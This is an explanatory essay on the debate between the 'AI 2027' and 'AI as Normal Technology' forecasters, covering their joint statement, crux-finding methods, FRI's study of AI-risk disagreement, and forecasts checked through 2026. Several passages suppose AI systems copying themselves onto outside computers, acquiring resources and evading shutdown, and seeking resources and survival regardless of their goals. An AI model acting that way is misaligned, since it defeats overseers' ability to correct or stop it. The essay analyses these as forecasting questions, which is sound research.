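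The original essay was also unclear. Told that chance sets a limit and that people are near it, most readers will picture a fixed ceiling. Narayanan and Kapoor explained in September that they hadn't meant a fixed number, and suggested that the phrase "irreducible error" might have caused the confusion. Better polling lowers the error, and so does better training, some of which may come from research done with AI. People can also use the new tools, so an advance in AI can improve the performance of both people and AI. One commenter on Alexander's post, who agreed with him overall, had got closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's meaning without this explanation. He took them to accept continued small gains, like those of each new generation of athletes, but to deny runaway gains.

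Part of Alexander's argument still holds after the correction. Tetlock seems to have got better forecasts largely by finding better forecasters, without needing better data. If so, anyone who had thought the pundits of 1980 were close to the limit would have been wrong even by Narayanan and Kapoor's definition. It doesn't follow that today's best teams are far from the limit. Alexander said there may not be much room left for improvement in forecasting, and he allowed in a footnote that the limit could be exactly where people are now. The two sides still disagree about how much evidence Narayanan and Kapoor have that the gap is small, which is a much narrower dispute than either side's tone suggests.

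### Guesses that turned into claims

Alexander was careful to mark his guesses, but he sometimes dropped the label later. Narayanan and Kapoor gave no date for the world beyond the one they describe. They only compared themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who couldn't have foreseen electricity. In the AI Futures Project post, Alexander inferred a gap of 50 to 100 years from this comparison, which he called a guess and "not a real estimate they've made". By the end of the same section, he was writing about what would follow if timelines are "as long as AIANT claim" (AIANT is his abbreviation for their essay).

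He treated their views on risk the same way. He noted that they made no explicit recommendation about "speculative" risks, and said he interpreted them as telling policymakers not to focus on those. A few paragraphs later, he called this their "dismissal" of such risks. In fact, they had recommended more research to find out whether the risks are real, and had told governments to be ready to change course. A critic can avoid this mistake by repeating "on my reading" every time the guess comes up, though the repetition makes the prose clumsier.

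Narayanan and Kapoor had presented restrictions on open models as a natural policy for people who fear superintelligence. Alexander, in turn, called this a straw man, because his team doesn't want to ban open-source AI while leaving the companies alone, and he doubted that more than a tiny minority of safety groups do. Narayanan and Kapoor hadn't attributed the policy to his team, but readers who saw the two essays as a pair might well have done so.

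### Why a worldview is hard to see from outside

Narayanan and Kapoor blame much of this on the gap between worldviews. In AI as Normal Technology, they write that a critic who takes one claim without its premises and definitions, and reads it with different assumptions, will think the person who made it is clueless. In the forecasting dispute, for example, Narayanan and Kapoor's claim looks silly if "human ability" means what a brain can do unaided.

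Their account also helps explain why they were unclear. They had remarked in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that people rarely spell out a view like theirs because it seems like the default to those who hold it. Given their assumptions, RSI changes little, so they hardly thought to discuss it, but a reader who thinks RSI changes everything sees a serious omission in the argument.

The two sides also disagreed about how fast AI was already spreading. Alexander argued that it was spreading fast, citing a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, a figure he found believable as a doctor himself. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that it wasn't, citing an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. The figures needn't conflict, because doctors can use ChatGPT in a decision without asking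 it for a diagnosis.

Narayanan and Kapoor warn against looking for a middle position, because people who combine parts of both worldviews may contradict themselves. They recommend moderated conversations, and had held eight to ten in a year. The participants can ask stupid questions because they edit the recording before anyone else hears it. People can also give a rival worldview some weight without adopting any of it. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander leaves room for very late dates, past 2045, partly because smart people such as Narayanan and Kapoor disagree.

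### The quarrel over dated scenarios

Members of the *AI 2027* team often ask Narayanan and Kapoor what the world will look like in 2027. The two answer that it will look much like 2025. The team then asks about 2035 or 2045, and treats their refusal to describe those years as a weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in AI as Normal Technology that this kind of forecasting makes sense only within the team's worldview. They think the future depends on choices that people and institutions haven't made yet. They also point to a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about the years to 2026. They found his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but say those about its social effects mostly pointed the wrong way, as he has conceded.

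Kokotajlo defends the practice in jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*. He thinks that writing down what people expect lets others hold them to it later, and that writers learn things from having to say what happens next. In a war game his team ran while preparing *AI 2027*, the players had AI design a reliable lie detector. The American and Chinese leaders could then check whether the other side meant to keep a treaty, while the president used the device to test officials' loyalty and set off a coup. The team hadn't thought of this before.

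In AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (October 2025), his colleagues ask people who propose AI policies to do the same exercise by writing a plausible story in which the policy makes things better. They compare the story to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid, which doesn't win the contract but exposes unrealistic plans. In one of their own drafts, the United States and China agreed to pause AI development. The team then realised that much of the technology for verifying such a pause didn't exist, so they added an earlier crash programme to develop it. They admit that a scenario can't easily show which parts its writer is sure of, and that writing one can make people overconfident.

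It is fairer to ask for a scenario about a policy than about a forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think anyone can foresee society in 2045, so a detailed story about that year would make them sound more confident than they are. But they do recommend policies, including wider access to open models. A critic can reasonably ask them what would happen if governments took that advice and AI then improved much faster than they expect. A one-page answer would be enough by the team's own standard.

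### Whether the account shields a view from testing

Anyone defending a worldview can say that critics misread it because they assumed a different one, and critics will find this hard to disprove. Narayanan and Kapoor are open to this objection because they call their core thesis a very weak claim, almost a tautology, and decline to look beyond a certain horizon. It isn't obvious what evidence could count against such a claim.

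People who expect superintelligence can protect their view in much the same way. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop on how far AI could automate AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that the participants easily talked past each other because they pictured the process differently. Some expected each gain in speed to help produce the next. Others were thinking of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about bottlenecks. If AI did 80% of the work instantly and people did the other 20% at their usual pace, the job would go only five times as fast. People who expect gains to compound take news that AI writes most of a company's code as the start of an explosion, while people who think of Amdahl's law take it as a sign that the company is getting closer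 to a ceiling.

Toner and colleagues found that people who expected slow AI progress and people who expected fast progress could each explain away evidence against their view. At the time, AI models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard. The slow-progress group could take this as a sign of limited intelligence, while the fast-progress group could blame the software that connected the models to the computer. When AI learned to do more research tasks, the slow-progress group could reply that those tasks were unusually easy to describe and check. New data alone may therefore not settle the argument. It would help if both sides said in advance what results they would accept as proving them wrong.

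### A statement that both sides would sign

Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* team, Sayash Kapoor, and Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher who works on AI, attended the workshop and were surprised to find no strong near-term disagreements. Carlini wrote the first draft of a joint statement, drawing on conversations with both teams at the workshop and elsewhere. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen, Narayanan and Kapoor then rewrote it several times until they were satisfied that it represented their views. Lifland, Larsen and colleagues published the statement in November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

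They first had to agree on a definition of "strong AGI", because people had been using the term to mean different things. They settled on something like "humans in the cloud", so a system that learned quickly but couldn't work independently or cooperate as well as the best people wouldn't count. With that definition, they could agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that it won't be one if somebody builds and deploys strong AGI within the next decade. Because both claims are conditional, nobody had to say how likely that was.

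The second claim partly answers the objection about shielding. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that strong AGI within a decade would mean their view had failed or was no longer useful. They had said elsewhere that people might not recognise AGI even after somebody built it, which would weaken the concession, but the new definition names abilities that people can look for. However, they think their framework might survive if strong AGI arrived more gradually.

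The policy section covers more ground than the debate between the two essays would suggest:

- **Alignment.** Nobody has solved it for current systems, and tests often miss the failures. People should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and not give it enough power to cause a catastrophe.
- **Critical systems.** Current AI should not have independent control of things like nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions.
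- **Transparency.** Companies should disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should test systems both during training and at the end of it. Whistleblowers and outside researchers need better legal protection.
- **Secrecy.** Rapid AI progress behind closed doors would be dangerous whichever side is right about RSI. Information about capabilities, safety methods and accidents should reach the public quickly.

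They also agreed that governments need more technical experts and that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good.

Lifland and colleagues listed their disagreements alongside their agreements and named who held each view. The *AI 2027* team expects other controls to fail as AI becomes more superhuman, so it considers alignment extremely important for strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor think alignment helps but would also rely on other ways of controlling AI. On recursive self-improvement (RSI), the *AI 2027* team expects capabilities to explode, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect obstacles such as a shortage of real-world data. A footnote quotes Narayanan and Kapoor on RSI from September. In another footnote, the *AI 2027* team says that AI might stop being normal slightly before strong AGI arrives.

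Giving both sides a veto probably did the most to make these descriptions accurate. Narayanan would hardly have signed a draft that gave him a timeline of 50 to 100 years, and Alexander would have objected to a summary of his argument that left out Tetlock. It also helped that Carlini had talked to both sides before writing and that each team described its own reasons. Shared definitions prevented some quarrels about words, and attaching names to each disagreement meant nobody had to accept a vague compromise. This doesn't prove that the method works better than an exchange of essays, because the people who used it had set out to agree, and Alexander wasn't among them.

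A veto also encourages weak wording, since people readily agree that something is possible. All six thought AI would soon match experts on most existing tests, but when they gave a date, they said only that this was possible by 2027 or 2028. The timing also made agreement easier, because the *AI 2027* team's forecasts had moved later by November 2025. The AI Futures Project has since moved some of them earlier again.

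The signatories could also leave out whatever they couldn't agree on. They didn't mention open models, although Narayanan and Kapoor want more of them. They left out Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism about controlling AI without aligning it, which the *AI 2027* team would have refused to endorse.

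## Finding the cruxes between worried and sceptical forecasters

A joint statement records what two sides already agree on. To find out why they still disagree, and what evidence would bring their views closer, they have to look for their cruxes. People can do this in ordinary conversation, and forecasters have tried to do it with numbers.

### Double crux

The Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit in California that teaches reasoning, developed a conversation method called double crux. Two people who disagree each name their cruxes, and keep going until they find a claim they disagree about that is a crux for both. They then set aside the original argument and investigate that claim together.

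Suppose Ines and Owen look for their cruxes. They first settle what they disagree about, which is whether companies should wait to build superintelligence until somebody can check its goals. Ines says she would stop objecting if developers could already choose an AI's goals reliably. Owen says he would want companies to wait if training could give an AI goals that its makers didn't intend and couldn't detect, but he thinks this only happens in films. Both views depend on what training does to an AI's goals, so they can look for experiments on that question, and whatever they find should shift one of their views.

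Many disagreements have no double crux. Recursive self-improvement, for example, is a crux for Scott Alexander but not for Narayanan and Kapoor. People also tend to hold a view for several reasons, so losing one may leave them almost as confident as before. Forecasters usually adjust a probability, perhaps from 20% to 15%, rather than switch from yes to no, so a method that suits them has to measure how much the answer to a question would change each person's forecast.

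### Putting numbers on a crux

In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), says that people who argue about AI policy rely on forecasts without stating them, and that hardly anyone says what belief they are starting from. A numerical version of double crux begins by asking for that belief. Each person gives three probabilities: that the catastrophe happens, that the crux event happens, and that the catastrophe happens if the crux event does. The probability of catastrophe without the crux event then follows from this equation:

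P(catastrophe) = P(crux) × P(catastrophe if crux) + P(no crux) × P(catastrophe if no crux)

Suppose Asha thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, and Bruno thinks there is a 0.1% chance. Asha also thinks there is a 30% chance that, by 2030, an AI will copy itself onto outside computers and evade attempts to shut it down. Bruno gives this a 5% chance.

| Chance of catastrophe | Asha | Bruno | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log-odds |
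|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 20% | 0.1% | 19.9 | 5.5 |
| If the AI escapes | 35% | 1% | 34 | 4.0 |
| If it doesn't | 13.6% | 0.05% | 13.5 | 5.7 |

If the AI escapes, both of them become more worried, with Asha going from 20% to 35% and Bruno from 0.1% to 1%. The gap between them widens from 19.9 to 34 percentage points, but it narrows from 5.5 to 4.0 in log-odds, which are the natural logarithm of the odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 20% chance has odds of 0.25. Asha's odds roughly double while Bruno's go up tenfold, so he moves three times as far as she does in log-odds.

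Whether the escape increased or reduced the disagreement between Asha and Bruno depends on the scale, and the right scale depends on the question. Someone deciding how much to spend on preventing the catastrophe should use percentage points, because the expected harm is proportional to the probability. By that measure, Asha and Bruno disagree more than before. Log-odds are better for comparing how two people respond to evidence, since evidence of a given strength multiplies anyone's odds by the same factor.

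Before 2030, Asha and Bruno can only estimate how far apart they will be on average. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) combines two people's estimates of a crux by taking the geometric mean of their odds, which is the square root of their product. For Asha and Bruno, this gives a 13% chance that the AI escapes. When the two outcomes are weighted by that chance, the expected gap falls to about 16 percentage points but stays at about 5.5 in log-odds. For a yes-or-no question, the paper's measure of disagreement is the gap in probability multiplied by the gap in log-odds. On that measure, Asha and Bruno can expect their disagreement to shrink by a little over a fifth. The paper calls a crux convergent if people should expect it to reduce their disagreement, as it does here, and divergent if they should expect it to push them further apart.

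They also measure how much one person expects to learn, which they call the value of information. If Asha's probability is q now and would become p after an answer, that answer is worth

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The value of information is the average of this quantity over both answers, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is. To compare people, the researchers divide it by what each person would expect to learn from an oracle that revealed whether the catastrophe will happen. The crux has about 6% of the oracle's value for Asha and 11% for Bruno. In absolute terms, she expects to learn more than 30 times as much from the crux as he does, because he is already so confident that even the oracle would probably confirm what he thinks.

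An event that would alarm someone can have little value by this measure if she thinks it is almost impossible. Rosenberg and colleagues call these events red flags. In everyday arguments people often call them cruxes too, which can make a remote possibility sound like the main point of disagreement.

### Eight weeks of argument

FRI had tried persuasion before, in a 2022 tournament where specialists and superforecasters discussed threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views. Some readers blamed the format. Peter McCluskey, a participant quoted in Scott Alexander's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), thought people had spread their efforts too thinly over 59 questions and would have preferred to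 concentrate on core cruxes. Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before the tournament.

In April and May 2023 FRI ran a smaller adversarial collaboration with 22 participants to test these explanations. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) is the journal version of the study, published in Risk Analysis. Eleven participants were "sceptics" who had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. Nine of these were superforecasters and two were specialists. The other eleven were "concerned" AI safety researchers and generalists, whom FRI expected to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that funded the project, recommended many of the concerned participants.

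The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant human extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A disaster that killed most people but allowed a recovery wouldn't count.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics did extra reading on AI risk and questioned experts from Google DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Both groups argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these calls.

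The project changed the forecasts very little. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six said this was because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Those three would probably have lowered their forecasts without the project.

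The arithmetic led one sceptic to raise his forecast, which started at 0.000001%. He mentioned on a call that there was perhaps a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change it, almost certainly upwards. He then realised that if he expected to raise it, it was already too low, so he multiplied it by ten. By the end it had reached 0.0001%.

The name "sceptic" suits some of these people badly. One said a 1% risk was high, and another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity just as they would to a 25% chance. A reader who learns only that the sceptics' median was 0.12% could easily think they weren't worried about AI.

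### The questions that would move them

The participants and the researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. FRI turned 33 of them into questions that participants answered in about ten minutes each, and prepared four questions for about an hour's work. Nearly all the questions are about events before or around 2030. The table gives each group's median chance of a "yes" on five of them, followed by its median chance of existential catastrophe after a "yes" and after a "no". The medians come from different people, so the weighted average of the last two doesn't always match the group's overall median chance of catastrophe.

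| Event | Concerned: chance | If yes | If no | Sceptics: chance | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 22.8% | 1% | 1% | 0.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% | 32.4% | 3% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster gives AI at least a 5% chance of causing extinction | 30% | 28% | 16.7% | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
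| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 18.9% | 2% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 23.8% | 5% | 0.10% | 0.10% |

The question about METR was the best convergent crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. In the pair that Rosenberg and colleagues use as typical, a sceptic with the pseudonym Blake gave catastrophe a 0.2% chance and a concerned participant called Yael gave it 22.9%. If METR found these abilities, Yael would rise to 30.5% and Blake only to 0.22%, so the gap would grow. If it didn't, Yael would fall to 19.4%. On average, they could expect the answer to narrow their disagreement by about 5%, or roughly one percentage point out of 22.7.

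Most of the expected agreement therefore comes from the concerned group gradually relaxing in worlds where the worrying evidence never appears, rather than from the two sides meeting in the middle. Some concerned participants would even find a positive result slightly reassuring, because it would show that testers could catch dangerous abilities in time.

It might be hard to find a question worth more than 5%, small as that figure is. Someone at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to reaching 1%, so the sceptics could never expect to move far. The question also leaves 70 years after 2030 for things to go wrong. The researchers didn't ask what people would think if several events happened together, so the results don't show how much of the gap all the cruxes would explain together. Each person's own best question was worth about 5% as much as an oracle to the median concerned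 participant and 10% as much to the median sceptic.

For each group, the most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The strongest divergent crux was also of this kind: alignment researchers becoming less worried would greatly reassure the concerned group but wouldn't move the median sceptic at all. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants assumed that if somebody whose reasoning they trusted had changed their mind, there must be good new evidence. They doubt that participants were just planning to copy their colleagues. Each side seems to have assumed that if the other's experts changed their minds, it would be for bad reasons.

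Some popular topics were nearly useless as cruxes. The median member of each group wouldn't change their forecast if the American economy grew an average of 4% a year to 2030, or if the government required companies to test AI before releasing it. Sometimes the problem was the wording. Both groups thought it mattered whether AI systems tend towards "instrumental convergence", which means seeking things like resources and survival whatever their final goals are. But they learned nothing from a question about published demonstrations of it, partly because nobody knew what would count as a demonstration.

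The concerned group's median forecast for the chance of economic growth above 15% in a single year by 2070 was 43%, and the sceptics' was 2%. Every sceptic gave a lower chance than every concerned participant. Yet people within both groups disagreed about what such growth would mean. Ten participants thought it would make catastrophe more likely and eight thought it would make it less likely. Some took it as a sign that AI had become dangerously powerful, and others as a sign that people had learned to control it. Two forecasters arguing about whether AI will cause an economic boom may be overlooking a bigger disagreement about whether a boom would be good news.

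These conditional forecasts are not very reliable. The concerned group's median chance of catastrophe if AI caused two growing disasters by 2030 was 37% after about ten minutes' thought, but 17% after about an hour on nearly the same question. Concerned participants also hadn't expected new policies to affect their forecasts much, yet several cited policy as their reason for lowering them that spring. People evidently have trouble predicting what will change their minds. Each group also had only eleven people, so many of the rankings could have come out differently by chance.

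### Agreement over a thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, FRI asked about a wider range of bad outcomes over a longer period. These included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and people's average rating of their own lives falling below 4 out of 10.

| When AI first causes one of these outcomes | Concerned median | Sceptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
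| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

The concerned group and the sceptics were fairly close on whether AI would eventually do serious harm, at 40% and 30% respectively, but far apart on when. Their median forecasts were also close, at 88% and 90%, on whether AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

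The sceptics expected a delay because the last few per cent of tasks might take a very long time, as they have with self-driving cars, and because robots might lag behind software. They also thought people might decide not to use powerful AI widely, or might find it too expensive. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely deployed, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

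The two groups still disagree substantially. When FRI asked whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years at some point before 2100, the worried group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%. Similar long-run totals are weak evidence of agreement, because nobody has shown that people can forecast events centuries away, and people who give a total of 30% or 40% may fear very different outcomes. The results do show that "AI won't cause extinction by 2100" and "AI will turn out fine" are separate claims, and a fair summary of the sceptics' view would keep them separate.

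### Misunderstanding or different starting points

In a final survey, FRI asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. Both groups did this well enough that Rosenberg and colleagues concluded misunderstanding wasn't the main cause of the disagreement. For instance, the concerned group correctly reported that sceptics think killing everyone is very hard, that the case for risk is mostly theoretical, and that people have controlled dangerous technologies before.

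This was an easier test than Bryan Caplan's, because the researchers compared the lists themselves, without judges from the other side. Some participants complained that their opponents had misunderstood them. The researchers accept that someone may be able to summarise an argument without understanding it deeply.

Each group also left out some of the other side's arguments. The sceptics said that 2100 was too soon for AI that could cause extinction, and that there was little evidence AI would want to harm people. Neither point appears in the concerned group's main list of sceptical arguments, although a few members mentioned delays elsewhere. Yet timing and AI's goals are two of the subjects that Rosenberg and colleagues think cause the long-term disagreement. The sceptics left out the concerned group's argument that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. They added that people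 should prepare for terrible outcomes even if these are unlikely, which the concerned group mentioned far less often. That argument comes naturally to someone who thinks the risk is small, but as a summary of what the concerned group believes, it comes close to an iron man.

The argument the sceptics left out shows that the two groups disagreed about the burden of proof. Both agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that AI would wipe out a species that had survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned group thought it was the claim that people would go on living safely alongside something more intelligent than they are, when the arrival of humans had driven many other large animals to extinction.

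A concerned participant called Teshi described how this affects the calculations. Sceptics list the steps that lead to extinction and multiply their probabilities, while the concerned group lists the conditions for survival and multiplies those. If extinction requires four things to go wrong, each with a 20% chance given the ones before, the risk is 0.16%. If survival requires three things to go right, each with a 93% chance, the risk is about 20%. Both calculations are correct, and their results are close to the two groups' final medians. The forecasters could argue about every probability without noticing that much of the difference came from the choice of list.

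CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* suggests another reason informed people might give such different numbers. Suppose a die has a star on one side, two blank sides, and three sides that nobody has seen. The evidence supports a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a star, but the chance could be as high as 4 in 6. CSET thinks uncertainty about AI is mostly ignorance of this kind and proposes reporting both figures, which it calls belief and plausibility. If sceptics tend to count only the risks they have seen evidence for, while worried forecasters also count those that nobody has ruled out, part of the gap between 0.12% and 20% may exist because the two groups are answering different questions.

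Misunderstanding may play a larger role in disagreement among AI experts in general. Severin Field asked 111 AI experts in 2025 about common arguments for and against AI safety research. Their views fell into two clusters, one treating AI as a tool people can control and the other as an agent they can't. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, and the least worried experts were generally the least familiar with ideas like it. Unfamiliarity could therefore explain some of the disagreement, but someone who finds the danger implausible also has little reason to read about it.

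FRI's sceptics had read about instrumental convergence for weeks, and several listed it among their opponents' best arguments, but their median forecast hardly moved. Explaining the concept to more AI researchers might therefore change some minds without closing the gap. But FRI had picked its sceptics from people who gave low forecasts in the earlier tournament, so they may have been unusually hard to persuade. The sceptics and the concerned group probably disagreed mainly because they started with different assumptions and heard few new facts in eight weeks. Even so, the gaps in their lists suggest that they understood each other's arguments better than the assumptions behind them.

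Participants in adversarial collaborations often fail to convert their opponents. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in them. About 34% described someone changing their beliefs, 24% described no change, and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group had worked out when each side's theory held. They could use studies to do this, whereas the AI forecasters had to rely mostly on arguments about events that hadn't happened yet.

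## Stated predictions checked against events to December 2026

Some dates that people in both camps gave have passed, and a few things have happened sooner than either camp expected. Checking a prediction means going back to what the person said. For example, someone whose median for AGI is 2031 isn't wrong if it arrives in 2029 or hasn't arrived by 2033.

Readers can also easily attribute a prediction to the wrong document. The newsletter Second Thoughts quoted a member of the *AI 2027* team as acknowledging that AI propaganda had been less effective than feared. A team member replied that *AI 2027* hadn't really depicted such propaganda by mid-2026, and pointed readers to Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario.

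### Forecasts that both sides signed

The joint statement of November 2025 contains several forecasts. Asterisk published them with very different degrees of confidence:

| Forecast | How firmly they put it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI matches experts on most existing benchmarks (standard tests) | Likely in the next few years | On track: AI has largely solved many that were hard in 2025 |
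| AI does so on every benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 | "Possible" by 2027 or 2028 | Open |
| Strong AGI doesn't arrive before 2029 | Probable, though "only barely" for the *AI 2027* team | It hasn't arrived, but that team has changed its mind |
| AI can't independently discover new science in early 2029 | Part of what they all expected | Overtaken |
| AI can't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website | Wouldn't much surprise them at the end of 2029 | Open |

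No outcome could prove the signatories wrong on the second and fifth forecasts. Even if AI still fails one of the listed tests in 2029, complete success may have been possible, and people who say they "wouldn't be surprised" by a failure haven't predicted one.

They were much more definite about science, and they were wrong. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a version for the proof checker Lean. The result implies that, for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, so computer scientists believe no fast method can do it. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, saying that the proof invents a completely new construction. In November the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers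 that had been open since 1859, was proved with the help of AI.

The signatories defined neither "science" nor "independent", so they could argue that mathematics isn't science, or that an AI isn't independent if people give it the problem. But most readers in 2025 would have thought the statement ruled out AI producing a new idea that settled a famous conjecture, and AI produced one more than two years before the forecast's date. Whether AI can choose its own questions, or make discoveries that need a laboratory, is a separate matter.

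The opponents disagreed about a lot, but here they all made the same mistake. They had seen much the same test results, so their forecasts weren't independent, and their agreement was weaker evidence than it might have seemed.

The proofs don't much weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's position. Before the proofs appeared, Kapoor and colleagues had already said that AI improves fastest at tasks with checkable answers, and a computer can check a proof line by line. People who expect superintelligence soon can point out that inventing a new construction was supposed to be the creative part.

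### The dates for strong AGI

The *AI 2027* team has moved its dates several times, in both directions. The AI Futures Project has published the history of two members' medians for AGI:

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* appeared | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
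| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

In 2025, Thomas Larsen's median also moved later, from 2031 to 2033. A critic who looks only at that year sees forecasters moving their dates later as time passes. Over the longer period, Lifland's median moved 25 years earlier, and Kokotajlo's forecasts in 2018 had implied a median of about 2070.

The forecast dates have moved earlier again this year. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The team shortened its forecasts slightly in August, in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*. On 10 November it shortened them a lot, and announced in a headline that the intelligence explosion looked likely in 2027 "after all".

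The forecasts under the headline are more careful. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately and substantially slows AI development. They mean an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, which is close to their definition of AGI, will arrive before 2028.

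If no such researcher has arrived by January 2028 and companies haven't slowed down, that will count heavily against the whole team. If companies do slow down, as the heads of several have proposed, the forecast won't have been tested. The two sides agreed about the next two years in the joint statement, but they no longer do.

### How closely events have followed *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* includes dated figures for 2025, which its authors have since checked. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated how fast each measure had moved compared with the scenario, with 100% meaning on schedule. Overall, the measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace by February 2026. In July, with more data, Lifland and Kokotajlo put the figure at about 75%.

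The average combines some very different results. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, later than the predicted date of June.

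The prediction about the length of coding task that AI can complete is harder to grade, because the team's original graph contained an error. Progress has run at 104% of the pace of a central path from the model the team meant to use, but at only 66% of the pace on the graph it published. Readers in April 2025 saw the graph, so they can reasonably hold the team to it. The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged across categories, and counting each prediction separately would have given a mean of 75%.

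Second Thoughts objected that the 65% came mostly from measures like benchmark scores and data centre construction, which are weak evidence of what AI can do in the real world. The team itself estimated that AI's speed-up of research was then only 17% of what they had predicted. A team member replied that the AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario's prediction. Revenue is better evidence of usefulness than a test score, since customers pay for what they use, but it doesn't measure whether AI speeds up research.

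Slower progress than *AI 2027* described doesn't show that its authors were wrong about the pace. When they published it, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggested thinking of it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that they expected about four in five futures to go more slowly. If events continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the jump from fully automated coding to superintelligence, which takes up 2027 in the scenario, would still come early, running from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power to slow, and adjusting for that gave mid-2028 to mid-2030.

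### AI's part in AI research

The team changed its mind in November because of evidence from METR, which spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. METR's researchers saw test scores for unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that they estimated Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They were confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the speedup, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

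If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, it makes progress about 1.7 times as fast by itself, the figure Lifland and colleagues use. They calculate that this is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although this part of the scenario had previously been the furthest behind. In August, the chance of such a speed-up by November was below 4% even in the most aggressive version of their model.

When a result had such a low probability under a model, it can mean that either the model or the measurement is wrong. Outsiders can't check the measurement properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers go faster. Lorica (2026),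 in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included.

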